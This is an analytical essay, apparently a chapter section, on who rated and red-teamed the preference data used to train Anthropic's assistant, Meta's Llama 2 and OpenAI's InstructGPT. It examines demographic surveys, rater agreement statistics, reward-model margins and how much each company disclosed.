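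Anthropic's number is also imprecise, because with only 320 comparisons the margin of error is about 5 points either way. Bai and colleagues suspect the sample was poor, because their reward model did several points worse on it than on the full set of test comparisons.

Raters may have disagreed with the researchers because they were careless, because the choices were close, or because they had different values. Anthropic's largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did, which suggests that at least some of the disagreement was random. If the raters had been unanimous on every comparison but consistently differed from the researchers on 37% of them, a reward model that predicted the raters perfectly would have agreed with the researchers only 63% of the time. But if the raters generally wanted what the researchers wanted and individuals often made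 mistakes, a reward model could learn the general tendency and agree with the researchers more often than a typical rater did. The difference was small, though, and on 320 comparisons it could be luck.

Ganguli and colleagues found further disagreement about harm. They had three Upwork raters review each of 1,000 red-teaming conversations and score, from 0 to 4, how far the red-teamer had succeeded in making the model say something bad. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.32 for the three reviewers and the original red-teamer together. Reducing the scores to success or failure raised it to 0.49, and also leaving out the original red-teamer raised it to 0.55. They describe this as poor to fair agreement. If all of these people lived in the United States, differences between countries cannot explain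 the disagreement.

### The survey of general and select workers

Anthropic sent an anonymous demographic survey to both groups, and published the answers of 115 general workers and 28 select workers.

| Question | Answer | General workers (115) | Select workers (28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Male | 47.0% (54) | 53.6% (15) |
| | Female | 52.2% (60) | 46.4% (13) |
| | Non-binary | 0.9% (1) | 0 |
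| Age | 18 to 24 | 0 | 7.1% (2) |
| | 25 to 34 | 25.2% (29) | 39.3% (11) |
| | 35 to 44 | 33.9% (39) | 42.9% (12) |
| | 45 to 54 | 23.5% (27) | 10.7% (3) |
| | 55 to 64 | 13.9% (16) | 0 |
| | 65 or over | 1.7% (2) | 0 |
| | Prefer not to say | 1.7% (2) | 0 |
| Ethnicity | White or Caucasian | 81.7% (94) | 67.9% (19) |
| | Black or African American | 8.7% (10) | 3.6% (1) |
| | Asian | 2.6% (3) | 10.7% (3) |
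| | Hispanic, Latino or Spanish | 0.9% (1) | 3.6% (1) |
| | American Indian or Alaska Native | 1.7% (2) | 0 |
| | Middle Eastern or North African | 0.9% (1) | 0 |
| | Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 0.9% (1) | 0 |
| | Other | 1.7% (2) | 14.3% (4) |
| | Prefer not to say | 0.9% (1) | 0 |
| Education | High school or some college | 34.8% (40) | 17.9% (5) |
| | College degree | 53.9% (62) | 57.1% (16) |
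| | Graduate or professional degree | 10.4% (12) | 14.3% (4) |
| | Other | 0.9% (1) | 3.6% (1) |
| | Prefer not to say | 0 | 7.1% (2) |
| Sexual orientation | Heterosexual or straight | 81.7% (94) | 89.3% (25) |
| | Gay or lesbian | 4.3% (5) | 7.1% (2) |
| | Bisexual | 12.2% (14) | 0 |
| | Questioning or unsure | 0.9% (1) | 3.6% (1) |
| | Other | 0.9% (1) | 0 |
| Disability | None | 92.2% (106) | 89.3% (25) |
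| | Mobility | 3.5% (4) | 3.6% (1) |
| | Vision | 0.9% (1) | 3.6% (1) |
| | Hearing | 0 | 3.6% (1) |
| | Cognitive | 0.9% (1) | 0 |
| | Self-care | 0.9% (1) | 0 |

About 30 people were in the select group, and 28 of them responded. That is a response rate of over 90%, so the missing answers could change the results only slightly. By comparison, OpenAI had heard from fewer than half of InstructGPT's raters.

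Select workers were younger than general workers. Almost half of them were under 35, compared with a quarter of general workers, and none was over 54. Of the select workers, 67.9% were White, compared with 81.7% of general workers. But each person in the select group accounts for 3.6 percentage points, so the share would have been 79% if three more of them had been White.

The select workers probably produced most of the 118,000 helpfulness comparisons, so their column is the better guide to who taught the assistant to be helpful, even though the general workers' column has more respondents. The general workers mainly did red-teaming, which supplied the other 44,000 of the 162,000 comparisons. Bai and colleagues do not say exactly how the two groups divided the work, and they note that their raters changed over the course of the project.

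### The same 115 answers in a second paper

The red-teaming paper appeared in September 2022. Its red team of 324 people, 307 from MTurk and 17 from Upwork, made 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models between November 2021 and June 2022. Each attack was a conversation in which a red-teamer tried to get the model to say something harmful. MTurk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations and could complete at least ten an hour, which came to at least $15 an hour, California's minimum wage. Upwork workers earned $20 an hour.

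Ganguli and colleagues also published a demographic table, which they describe as covering 115 of the 324 red-teamers. It must come from the same survey as the general workers' answers in the April paper, because the more than thirty counts that appear in both tables are all identical, including 54 men, 60 women, 94 White respondents and 14 bisexual respondents. The general workers' disability answers in the April paper add up to only 113, and the missing two people appear in the September table in an extra row for those who chose "Other". Adding the two tables would therefore count the same people twice.

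The text of the red-teaming paper gives slightly different figures from its table. Ganguli and colleagues write that 79% of their red-teamers were White and 66% had at least a college degree, but the 115 people in the table yield 81.7% and 64.3%. The figures in the text match the general and select workers combined:

White: (94 + 19) / (115 + 28) = 113/143 = 79.0%

College degree or higher: (74 + 20) / (115 + 28) = 94/143 = 65.7%

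Ganguli and colleagues seem to have calculated the percentages from both groups but printed a table for only one. If the red team included both groups, 143 of its 324 members answered the survey, or 44% rather than 35%. This would also explain the 17 people from Upwork, because Anthropic's general workers all came from MTurk.

The survey answers had been published by April, so the survey cannot include anyone who joined the red team in the last two months of data collection.

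### Comparing the raters with the American population

Ganguli and colleagues compare their figure of 79% White with a US census estimate of 75.8%, which measures something different, and conclude that White people were slightly over-represented.

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Nation Continues to Age as It Becomes More Diverse* (2022) explains that federal surveys ask about race and Hispanic origin in separate questions. A person can therefore be both White and Hispanic, and the Bureau includes Hispanic people in whichever racial categories they report. The 75.8% estimate thus includes millions of Hispanic White people.

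Anthropic listed "Hispanic, Latino, or Spanish" and "White or Caucasian" as separate answers. Each respondent seems to have given only one answer, because the ethnicity counts add up to exactly 115 and 28. Someone who was both Hispanic and White would therefore have had to choose. If such people chose "Hispanic", the right comparison is with Americans who are White and not Hispanic, who made up 57.8% of the population in the 2020 census (191.7 million of 331.4 million).

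| Respondents | White | Difference from 75.8% | Difference from 57.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| General workers | 81.7% | +5.9 points | +23.9 points |
| Select workers | 67.9% | −7.9 points | +10.1 points |
| Both groups | 79.0% | +3.2 points | +21.2 points |

Compared with the US population, White people were heavily over-represented among the general workers. Of the 115 general workers, 94 were White, and a random sample of 115 Americans would include at least 94 non-Hispanic White people less than one time in a million. The select workers were much closer to the population. Of the 28 select workers, 19 were White, and a random sample of 28 Americans would include at least 19 non-Hispanic White people about 19% of the time.

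The calculation assumes that Hispanic White raters called themselves Hispanic. Only 2 of the 143 respondents did, but about 27 would have if the group had matched the 18.7% Hispanic share of the population. Anthropic may have had very few Hispanic raters, or some of them may have chosen "White". If all 25 missing Hispanic people had done so, 88 of the 143 respondents (61.5%) would be non-Hispanic White, about 4 points above the national share. It seems unlikely that 25 of 27 people would pass over an option that named them, so the true gap for the two groups combined is probably closer to 21 points than to 4. Comparing the raters with adults alone would narrow the gap by a few points, because American children are less likely than adults to be non-Hispanic White.

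The education comparison may instead exaggerate the difference. Ganguli and colleagues compare their 66% with a national figure of 32.9%. *Census Bureau Releases New Educational Attainment Data* (2022) reports that 37.9% of people in the U.S. aged 25 and over had at least a bachelor's degree in 2021, and another 10.5% had a two-year associate degree as their highest qualification. Anthropic's survey offered the answer "College degree" without saying whether an associate degree counted. If respondents thought it did, the comparable national figure is 48.4%, and the raters still lead, but by 17 points rather than 33.

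### Shares of people and shares of labels

All these percentages are shares of people rather than of comparisons, and the two can differ widely. For example, suppose ten raters together produce 1,000 comparisons. Eight are White, and all ten answer a survey, so the survey result of 80% White is correct for the pool. Two of the ten work full-time and produce 400 comparisons each, while the other eight produce 25 each.

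| The two full-time raters | White share of people | White share of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Both White | 80% | 95% |
| One White | 80% | 57.5% |
| Neither White | 80% | 20% |

To tell which row applies, researchers would need to know how much work each respondent did.

Ganguli and colleagues report that about 50 of Anthropic's red-teamers made roughly 80% of the attacks. Those 50 averaged over 600 attacks each, while the other 270 or so people averaged about 28. The 115 people in the published table could therefore have made anywhere from about 8% of the attacks, if none of the 50 were among them, to about 85%, if all 50 were.

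Payment by the task encouraged some workers to produce attacks in bulk. Ganguli and colleagues found red-teamers who reused a template, asking for a term that began with a given letter and insulted a given group, then changing the letter or the group. One person could produce many attacks this way, all reflecting the same narrow idea of harm.

The effect could be large for the select workers too. Suppose that 14 of the 28 respondents came from each marketplace, that the MTurk half produced 82.5% of the comparisons, and that everyone on the same marketplace did equal work. Nine of the 28 respondents did not describe themselves as White. White raters would have produced 89% of the group's comparisons if all nine worked through Upwork, but 47% if all nine worked through MTurk. The survey's figure of 67.9% is compatible with either, and with a still wider range if some people on each marketplace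 worked much more than others.

Nobody can check these assumptions, because Anthropic kept the demographic answers anonymous and separate from the work. Ganguli and colleagues note that this prevented them from studying whether red-teamers' backgrounds affected their attacks. According to Anthropic's description of the data it released, each helpfulness or harmlessness comparison contains only a chosen text and a rejected one. The separate file of red-team conversations gives each red-teamer an arbitrary number and records whether they came from Upwork. Outsiders can use it to count each person's attacks, but not to find out anyone's age or ethnicity.

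There were good reasons to keep the survey anonymous. Only one select worker was Black, so linking the survey to the comparisons would have exposed all of that person's choices. Anthropic could still have asked respondents roughly how many conversations they completed in a week, then estimated each group's share of the comparisons without connecting anyone to a particular judgment.

The uneven workload also weakens one of Anthropic's reasons for trusting its raters' intuitions. Bai and colleagues hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for a lack of careful checking, but that depends on many people's errors cancelling out. When about 20 people produce 80% of the data, one prolific rater's quirks can still affect the result. Bai and colleagues recognise a related limit when they say that their reward models' predictions of preferences should hold for users "if they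 are well-represented by our crowdworker distribution".

### The case for independent alignment data

Near the end of their paper, Bai and colleagues argue that companies like theirs should not be the only ones to decide whose preferences train an AI model. They write that raters' common sense was good enough to test whether RLHF could make a model more helpful and harmless. But they had avoided the question of how an assistant that people use should behave, and they thought researchers should not answer it alone.

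Bai and colleagues suggest that an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could create a very high-quality set of comparisons. A new form of governance could give a broader range of people a say in how the organisation made and selected the comparisons. Developers could use them to train and test their models, and they might begin to set standards for how AI should behave. Bai and colleagues contrast this with the existing arrangement, in which private companies make these decisions opaquely and people with a financial interest hold the power. They call their proposal speculative and don't specify who would fund or run the organisation.

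Bai and colleagues also want developers to publish their existing comparisons. Outside researchers cannot check claims about safety without seeing the data behind them. Bai and colleagues say developers should keep alignment data separate from commercial data, since some companies might object that their comparisons contain users' private conversations. Cost is another reason to share. Ganguli and colleagues estimate that raters' pay for the red-teaming dataset came to at least $60,000, and that the full cost, including engineers and computing, was at least ten times that.

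A developer can train a harmful model by reversing the labels in alignment data. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this danger, but on the previous page they overstate the case for release by saying that nobody can argue against releasing such data on grounds of harm, as people do for language models. Ganguli and colleagues list the same danger among the disadvantages of releasing their red-team conversations, but they published the conversations in August 2022 after consulting academics and representatives of three other companies.

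An independent organisation would still have to decide whom to hire, what to tell them and how much any one person could contribute. It could make those decisions in public and publish each group's share of both the raters and the comparisons. But if many developers trained on the same dataset, any bias in its rater pool would spread to all their models, whereas companies that hire separately make different mistakes. Anthropic's release allowed outside researchers to audit its comparisons, but Meta also used them in training Llama 2, so the choices of a few dozen people on MTurk and Upwork helped to shape another company's model.

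## July 2023: Meta's unnamed vendors for Llama 2

In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2, a family of language models that anyone could download. The release included Llama 2-Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF to hold conversations. In *LLAMA 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) complain that the work of fitting rival chat models to human preferences was "often not transparent or easily reproducible". They describe the tasks, instructions and tests that Meta gave its own raters in some detail, but say almost nothing about who the raters were.

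### Written answers, and a difference between vendors

Meta's raters began by writing examples for the model to imitate, making up both the prompt and the answer. Meta had started with public collections of such examples but found many poor and repetitive. It set aside millions of them, got better results from far fewer examples written by its vendors' raters, and stopped collecting at 27,540.

Meta told raters to write answers that were informative, truthful, relevant, clear and harmless. If a prompt could lead to a problematic answer, they were to put harmlessness ahead of informativeness and helpfulness. OpenAI had told InstructGPT's raters to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness when producing training data.

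In one published example, the prompt is a request for a brutal roast with swearing. The rater wrote a refusal, saying that vulgar language or intentionally hurting someone's feelings is never acceptable. Many people enjoy a roast and would disagree with "never". The rater may have disagreed too, since the instructions favoured a refusal regardless of the rater's own view.

Touvron and colleagues also report that different annotation platforms and vendors can lead to "markedly different downstream model performance". This is the closest they come to saying that it matters who the raters are. They give no figures, and they don't say how many vendors they compared or what the better ones did differently. One vendor might have trained its raters more thoroughly, paid them more or hired better writers, so the remark is good evidence that the choice of vendor matters but only weak evidence that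 raters' nationality or age does.

To check the quality of the written answers, the researchers compared 180 of them with answers from the model they had trained. The model's answers were often as good, so Meta moved most of its effort to having raters compare answers.

### 1.4 million comparisons in 14 batches

For each comparison, a rater wrote a prompt and chose between two answers, usually from different versions of the model. The rater also marked the chosen answer as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which included "unsure"). Conversations could continue after a comparison and averaged 3.9 turns.

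Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons for Llama 2, almost nine times as many as Anthropic had. They arrived in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356 as Meta added raters and the existing ones got faster. The last seven batches supplied 80% of the total, so raters who joined late could have had more influence than the original ones.

The size of the last batch gives a rough idea of how many raters there were. If 40 people had produced it in a 40-hour week, each would have had to finish a comparison every 23 seconds. Each comparison involved writing a prompt and reading two answers of perhaps 200 words each. At two minutes per comparison, finishing the batch in a week would have taken about 210 full-time raters, and at five minutes about 520. Meta therefore probably had hundreds of raters by the end, unless the batch took much longer than a week.

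Raters judged some pairs of replies for helpfulness and others for safety, with separate guidelines for each. In the safety task, they wrote prompts meant to provoke a bad answer and then chose the safer of the two replies. Anthropic had let its red-teamers decide what counted as harmful, but Meta gave its raters a list: criminal activity, hateful or harmful behaviour, and unqualified advice on subjects such as medicine and law. It also said a good reply would deal with any immediate danger, explain the risks and then add further information if possible.

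Each safety comparison carried a label recording which of the answers were safe.

| Safety label | Share of safety comparisons | How often the safety reward model predicted the rater's choice |
|---|---|---|
| The preferred answer was safe and the other was not | 18% | 94.3% |
| Both answers were safe | 47% | 56.9% |
| Both answers were unsafe | 35% | 59.9% |

Meta removed cases in which a rater preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, so the table has no row for them. Touvron and colleagues write that they believe people will also prefer safer answers, but they don't say how many cases they removed. Some of these choices were probably mistakes, since the task was to pick the safest answer. Others may have come from raters who thought the guidelines were too strict.

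The right-hand column suggests that the reward model learned Meta's distinction between safe and unsafe answers very well but learned little else about the raters' preferences. When both answers were safe or both were unsafe, its predictions were only slightly better than chance. The raters may have had no consistent preference in those cases. But their choices would also be hard to predict if two groups of raters had opposite preferences, so the low figures do not rule out differences between groups.

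### Strong preferences count for more

Anthropic had discarded comparisons marked with the weakest preference and given the rest equal weight. Meta kept all four strengths and added a margin, m, to the loss for its reward model:

−log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) − m )

The margin makes training push the two scores further apart when the rater strongly preferred one answer. Meta tried two sets of margins. One used 3, 2, 1 and 0, going from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better", and the other used 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Either set raised the helpfulness reward model's accuracy by about half a percentage point.

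Margins also change who wins a disagreement. Suppose again that six raters in ten prefer answer A and four prefer B. Without margins, the best-fitting score gap is 0.41 in favour of A. Now suppose the six consider A only negligibly better, while the four consider B significantly better. With the larger margins, the loss is smallest where

0.6 σ(−d) = 0.4 σ(d + 3)

which gives d = −0.48, so the reward model favours B. With the smaller margins, the gap is 0.03 and the answers are almost tied.

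This may be reasonable if the four care more. But some people use the top of a scale more readily than others, and the loss is the same in both cases.

### Four tests with fixed pass marks

Meta tested candidates before letting them work on its data.

| Test | What the candidate did | Pass mark | Whose judgement set the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Took timed sections on grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, 50 minutes in all | 90% on the first section, then an average of 4 on the other two | Not stated |
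| Sensitive topics and ranking | Answered 42 questions, including two that required a written answer | 80% agreement, and 4 out of 5 for the writing | Meta's team |
| Quality | Graded and ranked answers in 31 questions | Agreement on more than 26 | Members of Meta's team, who had answered the questions first |
| Writing | Answered at least 6 of 18 prompts | An average above 4 | Meta's team, which read every answer |

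If the language test was in English, as most of the training data was, it would have excluded many people who speak English as a second language. Unlike the language test, the other three clearly measured agreement with Meta, since a candidate needed to share the team's view of what was sensitive, which answer was better and what a finished answer should look like.

The quality test had a demanding pass mark of at least 27 out of 31, or 87%. A candidate who agreed with the team 90% of the time in the long run would pass about four times in five, but one who agreed 80% of the time would pass less than one time in four. OpenAI had used a soft cutoff of 75% for InstructGPT's raters, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because Meta's questions may have been easier. When researchers on OpenAI's summary project judged the same pairs of summaries, they agreed with one another only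 73% of the time, so Meta must have used clearer cases or had a more like-minded team. Touvron and colleagues don't explain how they chose the right answer when team members disagreed.

Meta also had content managers review the raters' work. They approved what met the guidelines, could correct small faults themselves, and rejected anything that needed major changes. The entrance tests, guidelines, reviewers and discarded safety comparisons left a rater with unusual opinions few chances to affect Llama 2-Chat. The opinions of Meta's own staff passed these checks most easily, and Meta did not publish the staff's backgrounds either.

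### What Meta left out

Touvron and colleagues do not name any vendor or say how many they used. They do not report how many raters there were, which countries they lived in, what they earned, or their age, gender, ethnicity, education or first language, and they do not mention a survey. They also do not say how the raters divided the work or how many candidates failed the tests. OpenAI had thanked 39 of InstructGPT's raters by name, whereas Meta thanked its raters as a group and named 15 people who had organised the work and checked its quality.

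Meta also did not release its comparisons, so outsiders cannot examine them as they can Anthropic's. Interconnects' newsletter article *Llama 2* estimated that the comparisons would have cost about $25 million at market rates, or around $18 each, though it also gives lower figures. The estimate is for what a developer pays a vendor, and the raters' share could be much smaller. In 2024, Meta reported on Llama 2 again for Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*.

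Meta disclosed a little more about its red team. More than 350 people, including Meta employees, contract workers and staff from outside vendors, tried to make the model misbehave. Some were specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, election fraud and civil rights. Touvron and colleagues write that the team also included people "representative of a variety of socioeconomic, gender, ethnicity, and racial demographics", but they give no figures, and without them the description would fit almost any group of 350 people. Meta used the red team's conversations in training, so the description covers some of the people who shaped Llama 2-Chat, but not the raters who made the 1.4 million comparisons, except for any who also served on the red team.

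### Agreement among the people who graded the model

Meta published agreement statistics only for the raters who evaluated finished models. For helpfulness, three raters compared each pair of answers, one from Llama 2-Chat and one from another model such as ChatGPT, on a seven-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". For safety, three raters scored each answer from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a violation.

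Touvron and colleagues measured agreement between raters with Gwet's AC2. Like Fleiss's kappa, it is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, but it gives partial credit when ratings are close but not identical. Agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 for helpfulness, and was lower when the two models were closely matched. For safety, it ranged from 0.70 to 0.95 and averaged 0.92 on Llama 2-Chat's answers.

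The safety figures look far better than those from Anthropic's red-teaming project, where Fleiss's kappa was between 0.32 and 0.55. Much of the difference could come from the choice of statistic. Both have the form

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

but they define chance differently. Let q be the share of judgements that call an answer a violation. When there are only two possible judgements, kappa takes chance agreement to be q² + (1 − q)², while the simplest version of Gwet's statistic takes it to be 2q(1 − q). Suppose that q is 5% and two raters agree 95% of the time. Chance agreement is then 90.5% for kappa and 9.5% for Gwet's statistic, so kappa is 0.47 and Gwet's statistic is 0.94. The same judgements can look mediocre or excellent.

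Gwet's statistic is therefore likely to be high when violations are rare, and Meta found higher values for models that seldom broke the rules. An average of 0.92 shows that raters mostly agreed that Llama 2-Chat's answers were acceptable. It does not show that they would agree about a difficult case or measure their agreement on the training comparisons. Touvron and colleagues say only that raters agreed more often on those comparisons when one answer was clearly better.

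### Comparisons from other companies' raters

Meta trained its reward models on its own raters' comparisons and on a slightly larger number from seven public datasets.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Who or what chose the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, helpfulness | 122,387 | Anthropic's raters |
| Anthropic, harmlessness | 43,966 | Anthropic's red-teamers |
| OpenAI, summaries | 176,625 | Raters in OpenAI's summary project |
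| OpenAI, WebGPT | 13,333 | Raters for a model that searched the web |
| Stack Exchange | 1,038,480 | Users voting on a question-and-answer site |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 74,882 | Reddit users voting on comments |
| Synthetic GPT-J | 33,139 | No rater, because the data is synthetic |
| Meta | 1,418,091 | Meta's raters |

Some of Llama 2's raters are therefore documented, though not by Meta. They include Anthropic's crowdworkers, recruited mainly on MTurk in the United States, and the raters in OpenAI's 2020 survey. Meta's list doesn't include InstructGPT's comparisons. Its count for OpenAI's summaries is nearly three times the 64,832 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues reported. Meta doesn't explain the difference, but the public files may include judgements that OpenAI collected to evaluate its models.

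Meta trained early reward models on the public comparisons while it waited for its own raters' work. When that work arrived, the researchers kept the public data in the training set because it did not seem to do any harm. They hoped it would make the reward models better at scoring unfamiliar answers and harder for the language model to exploit.

Meta then trained two reward models, because the more helpful answer is sometimes the less safe one. It trained the helpfulness model on all of its helpfulness comparisons and an equal amount of other data, drawn from its safety comparisons and the public datasets. (The wording could also mean equal amounts from each of those two sources.) If Meta drew individual comparisons at random, Anthropic's helpfulness data made up between 2% and 4% of the mix and OpenAI's summaries between 3% and 6%. Stack Exchange votes would have made up between 17% and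 32%, so anonymous forum users probably influenced this reward model more than all of Anthropic's and OpenAI's paid raters combined.

Anthropic's raters had a larger part in the safety model. Meta trained it on all of its own safety comparisons and all of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, which together made up 90% of the mix. Helpfulness data from Meta and the public datasets made up the other 10%. (Interconnects took the 90% to be Meta's own data alone, but the sentence in Meta's paper puts Anthropic's harmlessness data in the same 90%.)

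Anthropic's exact share depends on how many safety comparisons Meta had, which Touvron and colleagues do not report. In one experiment they used about 900,000 helpfulness comparisons and 100,000 safety comparisons, and described the latter as all of their safety data. On that figure, Anthropic's share of the mix was

0.9 × 43,966 / (100,000 + 43,966) = 27%

But those two numbers add up to only a million, so Meta may have run the experiment before the last batches came in. If the other 418,000 comparisons all concerned safety, Anthropic's share falls to 7%.

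The final stage of training combined the two reward models. Meta used the safety score for answers to prompts it had tagged as ones that might draw an unsafe answer, and for any other answer that the safety model scored below 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. All remaining answers received the helpfulness score. Anthropic's red-teamers therefore had their greatest influence on how Llama 2-Chat handles dangerous requests.

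Meta's tests give some evidence of whether its raters and Anthropic's had similar preferences. Meta's helpfulness reward model predicted 72.0% of the choices in Anthropic's helpfulness data but only 63.2% of those in Meta's own. A reward model from the Open Assistant project, which had not trained on Meta's comparisons, predicted 67.7% of the choices in Anthropic's data and 53.8% in Meta's, only slightly better than guessing. Meta's raters may have had different preferences from Anthropic's, but they also faced harder choices. As Llama 2-Chat improved, the two answers they compared became more alike, and they marked a growing share of their choices "negligibly better". Meta could have separated the two explanations by asking some of its own raters to judge Anthropic's pairs of answers.

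## The three disclosures side by side

The table compares the published details about the raters for InstructGPT (Ouyang et al.), Anthropic's data (Bai et al.; Ganguli et al.) and Llama 2 (Touvron et al.). Anthropic has two columns because it reported its select and general workers separately.

| | OpenAI, InstructGPT | Anthropic, select workers | Anthropic, general workers | Meta, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
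| Source of raters | Upwork and Scale AI | MTurk and Upwork, about half each | MTurk | Vendors, names not disclosed |
| Number | About 40 | About 30 | Not disclosed separately; the red team had 324 people | Not disclosed |
| Country | At least ten nationalities; said to live mostly in the US or Southeast Asia | US for the MTurk half, very likely US for the rest | US | Not disclosed |
| How chosen | Four tests, mainly of agreement with researchers | Researchers' opinion of their conversations | Masters status on MTurk | Four tests, mainly of agreement with Meta's team |
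| Who defined a good answer | Researchers, in written instructions | Mostly the raters | Mostly the raters | Meta, in written guidelines |
| Survey respondents | 19 | 28 | 115 | Not disclosed |
| Aged under 35 | 73.7% (14) | 46.4% (13) | 25.2% (29) | Not disclosed |
| Degree or higher | 89.5% (17) | 71.4% (20) | 64.3% (74) | Not disclosed |
| Largest groups | Southeast Asian 52.6%, White 31.6% | White 67.9%, "Other" 14.3%, Asian 10.7% | White 81.7%, Black 8.7% | Not disclosed |
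| Pay | Not disclosed | Upwork by the hour, MTurk by the task; amounts for helpfulness work not disclosed | $7.50 to $9.50 for five red-teaming conversations | Not disclosed |
| Labels released | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Anthropic published the most about its raters and also gave them the most freedom to decide what a good answer was, so its demographic figures are the most likely to matter. Meta published the least, but its tests and guidelines left raters less room for their own opinions, although the raters wrote their own prompts and their backgrounds could still affect which subjects came up. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), an audit of public documents from five AI developers, argues that alignment work has focused on computational techniques and paid limited attention to the values and data that go into a model. A demographic survey of raters fills only part of that gap, because it leaves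 out the people who wrote the instructions.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic write that they tried to pay everyone "significantly above" California's minimum wage, but the lowest red-teaming rate came to exactly the minimum for a worker who completed ten conversations an hour.

The last row matters because an outside researcher checking a rater pool's influence would ideally have both the comparisons and the model trained on them. Anthropic released its comparisons but not its models, Meta released Llama 2 but not its own comparisons, and OpenAI released neither for InstructGPT. As of 2026, there was still no open model with fully open human preference data, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

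### Small surveys of small pools

About 48% of OpenAI's raters answered its survey, compared with about 93% of Anthropic's select workers. Anthropic's 115 general workers make up 35% of the red team; if the select workers also took part, the two groups together make up 44%. Meta published no survey, so the only surveyed people whose choices were used to train Llama 2 had worked for Anthropic or OpenAI.

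It is tempting to trust the survey with 115 answers more than the one with 28. For describing a particular pool, though, the share of people who answered matters as well as the number. If the respondents are a random sample, the 95% margin of error for a group that makes up about half of the pool is roughly

1.96 × √( (0.25 / n) × (N − n) / (N − 1) )

where n is the number of respondents and N is the size of the pool. The margin is 16.5 percentage points for OpenAI's 19 out of 40, 7.4 points for 115 red-teamers out of 324, and only 4.9 points for Anthropic's 28 out of 30. When nearly everyone has answered, there is little left to be wrong about.

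On that assumption, OpenAI's raters were almost certainly younger than Anthropic's select workers, since the gap of 27 points is larger than the two margins combined. But people chose whether to respond, and young raters might have been more willing to. The following table drops the assumption and allows for any answers from the people who didn't respond. It treats the pools as exactly 40 and 30 people, and "prefer not to say" as a missing answer.

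| Share of the whole pool | OpenAI | Anthropic, select workers | Which was higher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 35% to 87.5% | 43% to 50% | Unknown |
| Degree or higher | 42.5% to 95% | 67% to 80% | Unknown |
| Women | 20% to 75% | 43% to 50% | Unknown |
| Asian | 25% to 80% | 10% to 17% | OpenAI |

Only the last comparison holds. At least ten of OpenAI's raters called themselves Asian, compared with three of Anthropic's select workers, or five if both people who didn't respond are counted as Asian. Even this result is uncertain, because four select workers chose "Other" and some of them may have had partly Asian ancestry.

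### Different questions, different boxes

OpenAI and Anthropic both asked raters about gender, age, ethnicity and education. OpenAI also asked about nationality, while Anthropic asked about sexual orientation and disability. The surveys therefore don't show whether InstructGPT's raters included any gay or disabled people, or how many of Anthropic's raters were citizens of another country.

The "country" row of the first table mixes nationality, which OpenAI reported, with place of residence, which Anthropic described. A Filipino rater living in Chicago would count as Filipino in OpenAI's survey and as US-based in Anthropic's description. An American living in Manila would count as American in OpenAI's survey but could not have joined Anthropic's US-based pool.

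Age is the easiest subject to compare, because OpenAI and Anthropic used the same brackets. Education is harder to compare because OpenAI offered "undergraduate degree" and Anthropic offered "college degree", which some people with a two-year qualification may have chosen. Anthropic also let people decline to answer, as two of the 28 select workers did. OpenAI's results list no such option, although its respondents could apparently leave a question blank.

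The ethnicity questions differ most. OpenAI asked "What ethnicities do you identify as?" and accepted several answers, while Anthropic recorded one per person. OpenAI's 19 respondents gave 22 answers, of which six were "White", so up to three of those six people could also have named another ethnicity. If OpenAI had recorded only one answer per person, it could have counted three to six White respondents, or 16% to 32%. The difference could therefore be larger than OpenAI's published 31.6% and Anthropic's 67.9% suggest, but White people were a much smaller share of OpenAI's respondents either way.

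The answer options also limit the comparison. OpenAI listed Southeast Asian and East Asian separately and had no South Asian option, whereas Anthropic had a single option for all Asians. The table above merges OpenAI's categories to match Anthropic's, but Anthropic's can't be split, so a reader can't tell whether its three Asian select workers were of Indian or Korean descent, for example.

Neither survey reports politics, religion or income, which are often what people who worry about a model's values care about most. The published answers are poor substitutes. For example, 20 of Anthropic's 28 select workers had a degree, but this doesn't establish their politics. Graduates in the United States include many Democrats and many Republicans, and 20 people selected for their writing and their willingness to work on MTurk or Upwork may not resemble graduates in general. A claim that these raters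 leaned left, or that few of them were religious, would need evidence from outside the surveys.

### Why 73% does not beat 63%

OpenAI's raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time, while Anthropic's raters agreed with its researchers about 63% of the time. Because these rates measure different kinds of agreement, we can't conclude from them that OpenAI's raters were more careful, even though Bai and colleagues call their own figure poor by comparison with OpenAI's.

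Suppose that a fraction p of raters prefer answer A, and that a researcher prefers it with probability q. A rater and a researcher then agree with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If a pool of raters splits 84 to 16 on every comparison, two of them will agree about 73% of the time, which matches OpenAI's figure. Researchers who always side with the majority would agree with these raters 84% of the time, while researchers who side with the majority only 69% of the time would agree with them 63% of the time. The same pool could therefore produce both OpenAI's number and Anthropic's, without any difference in care or skill.

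Two useful figures on rater agreement are missing. Ouyang and colleagues did not publish how often their raters agreed with researchers once work began. The 75% in their screening test was a soft cutoff for admission, and the average among those admitted could have been higher. Bai and colleagues had raters review one another's conversations, but did not publish how often the raters chose the same answer.

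Even if the figures matched, the tasks would differ. InstructGPT's raters mostly judged answers to other people's prompts, so two raters who disagreed had usually read the same words, and both had to guess what the customer wanted. Anthropic's raters wrote their own questions. A rater who asks for "something light for dinner" knows whether that means few calories or little cooking, but a researcher reading the conversation later does not. Some of Anthropic's 37% disagreement may have arisen because the researchers didn't know what the rater meant.

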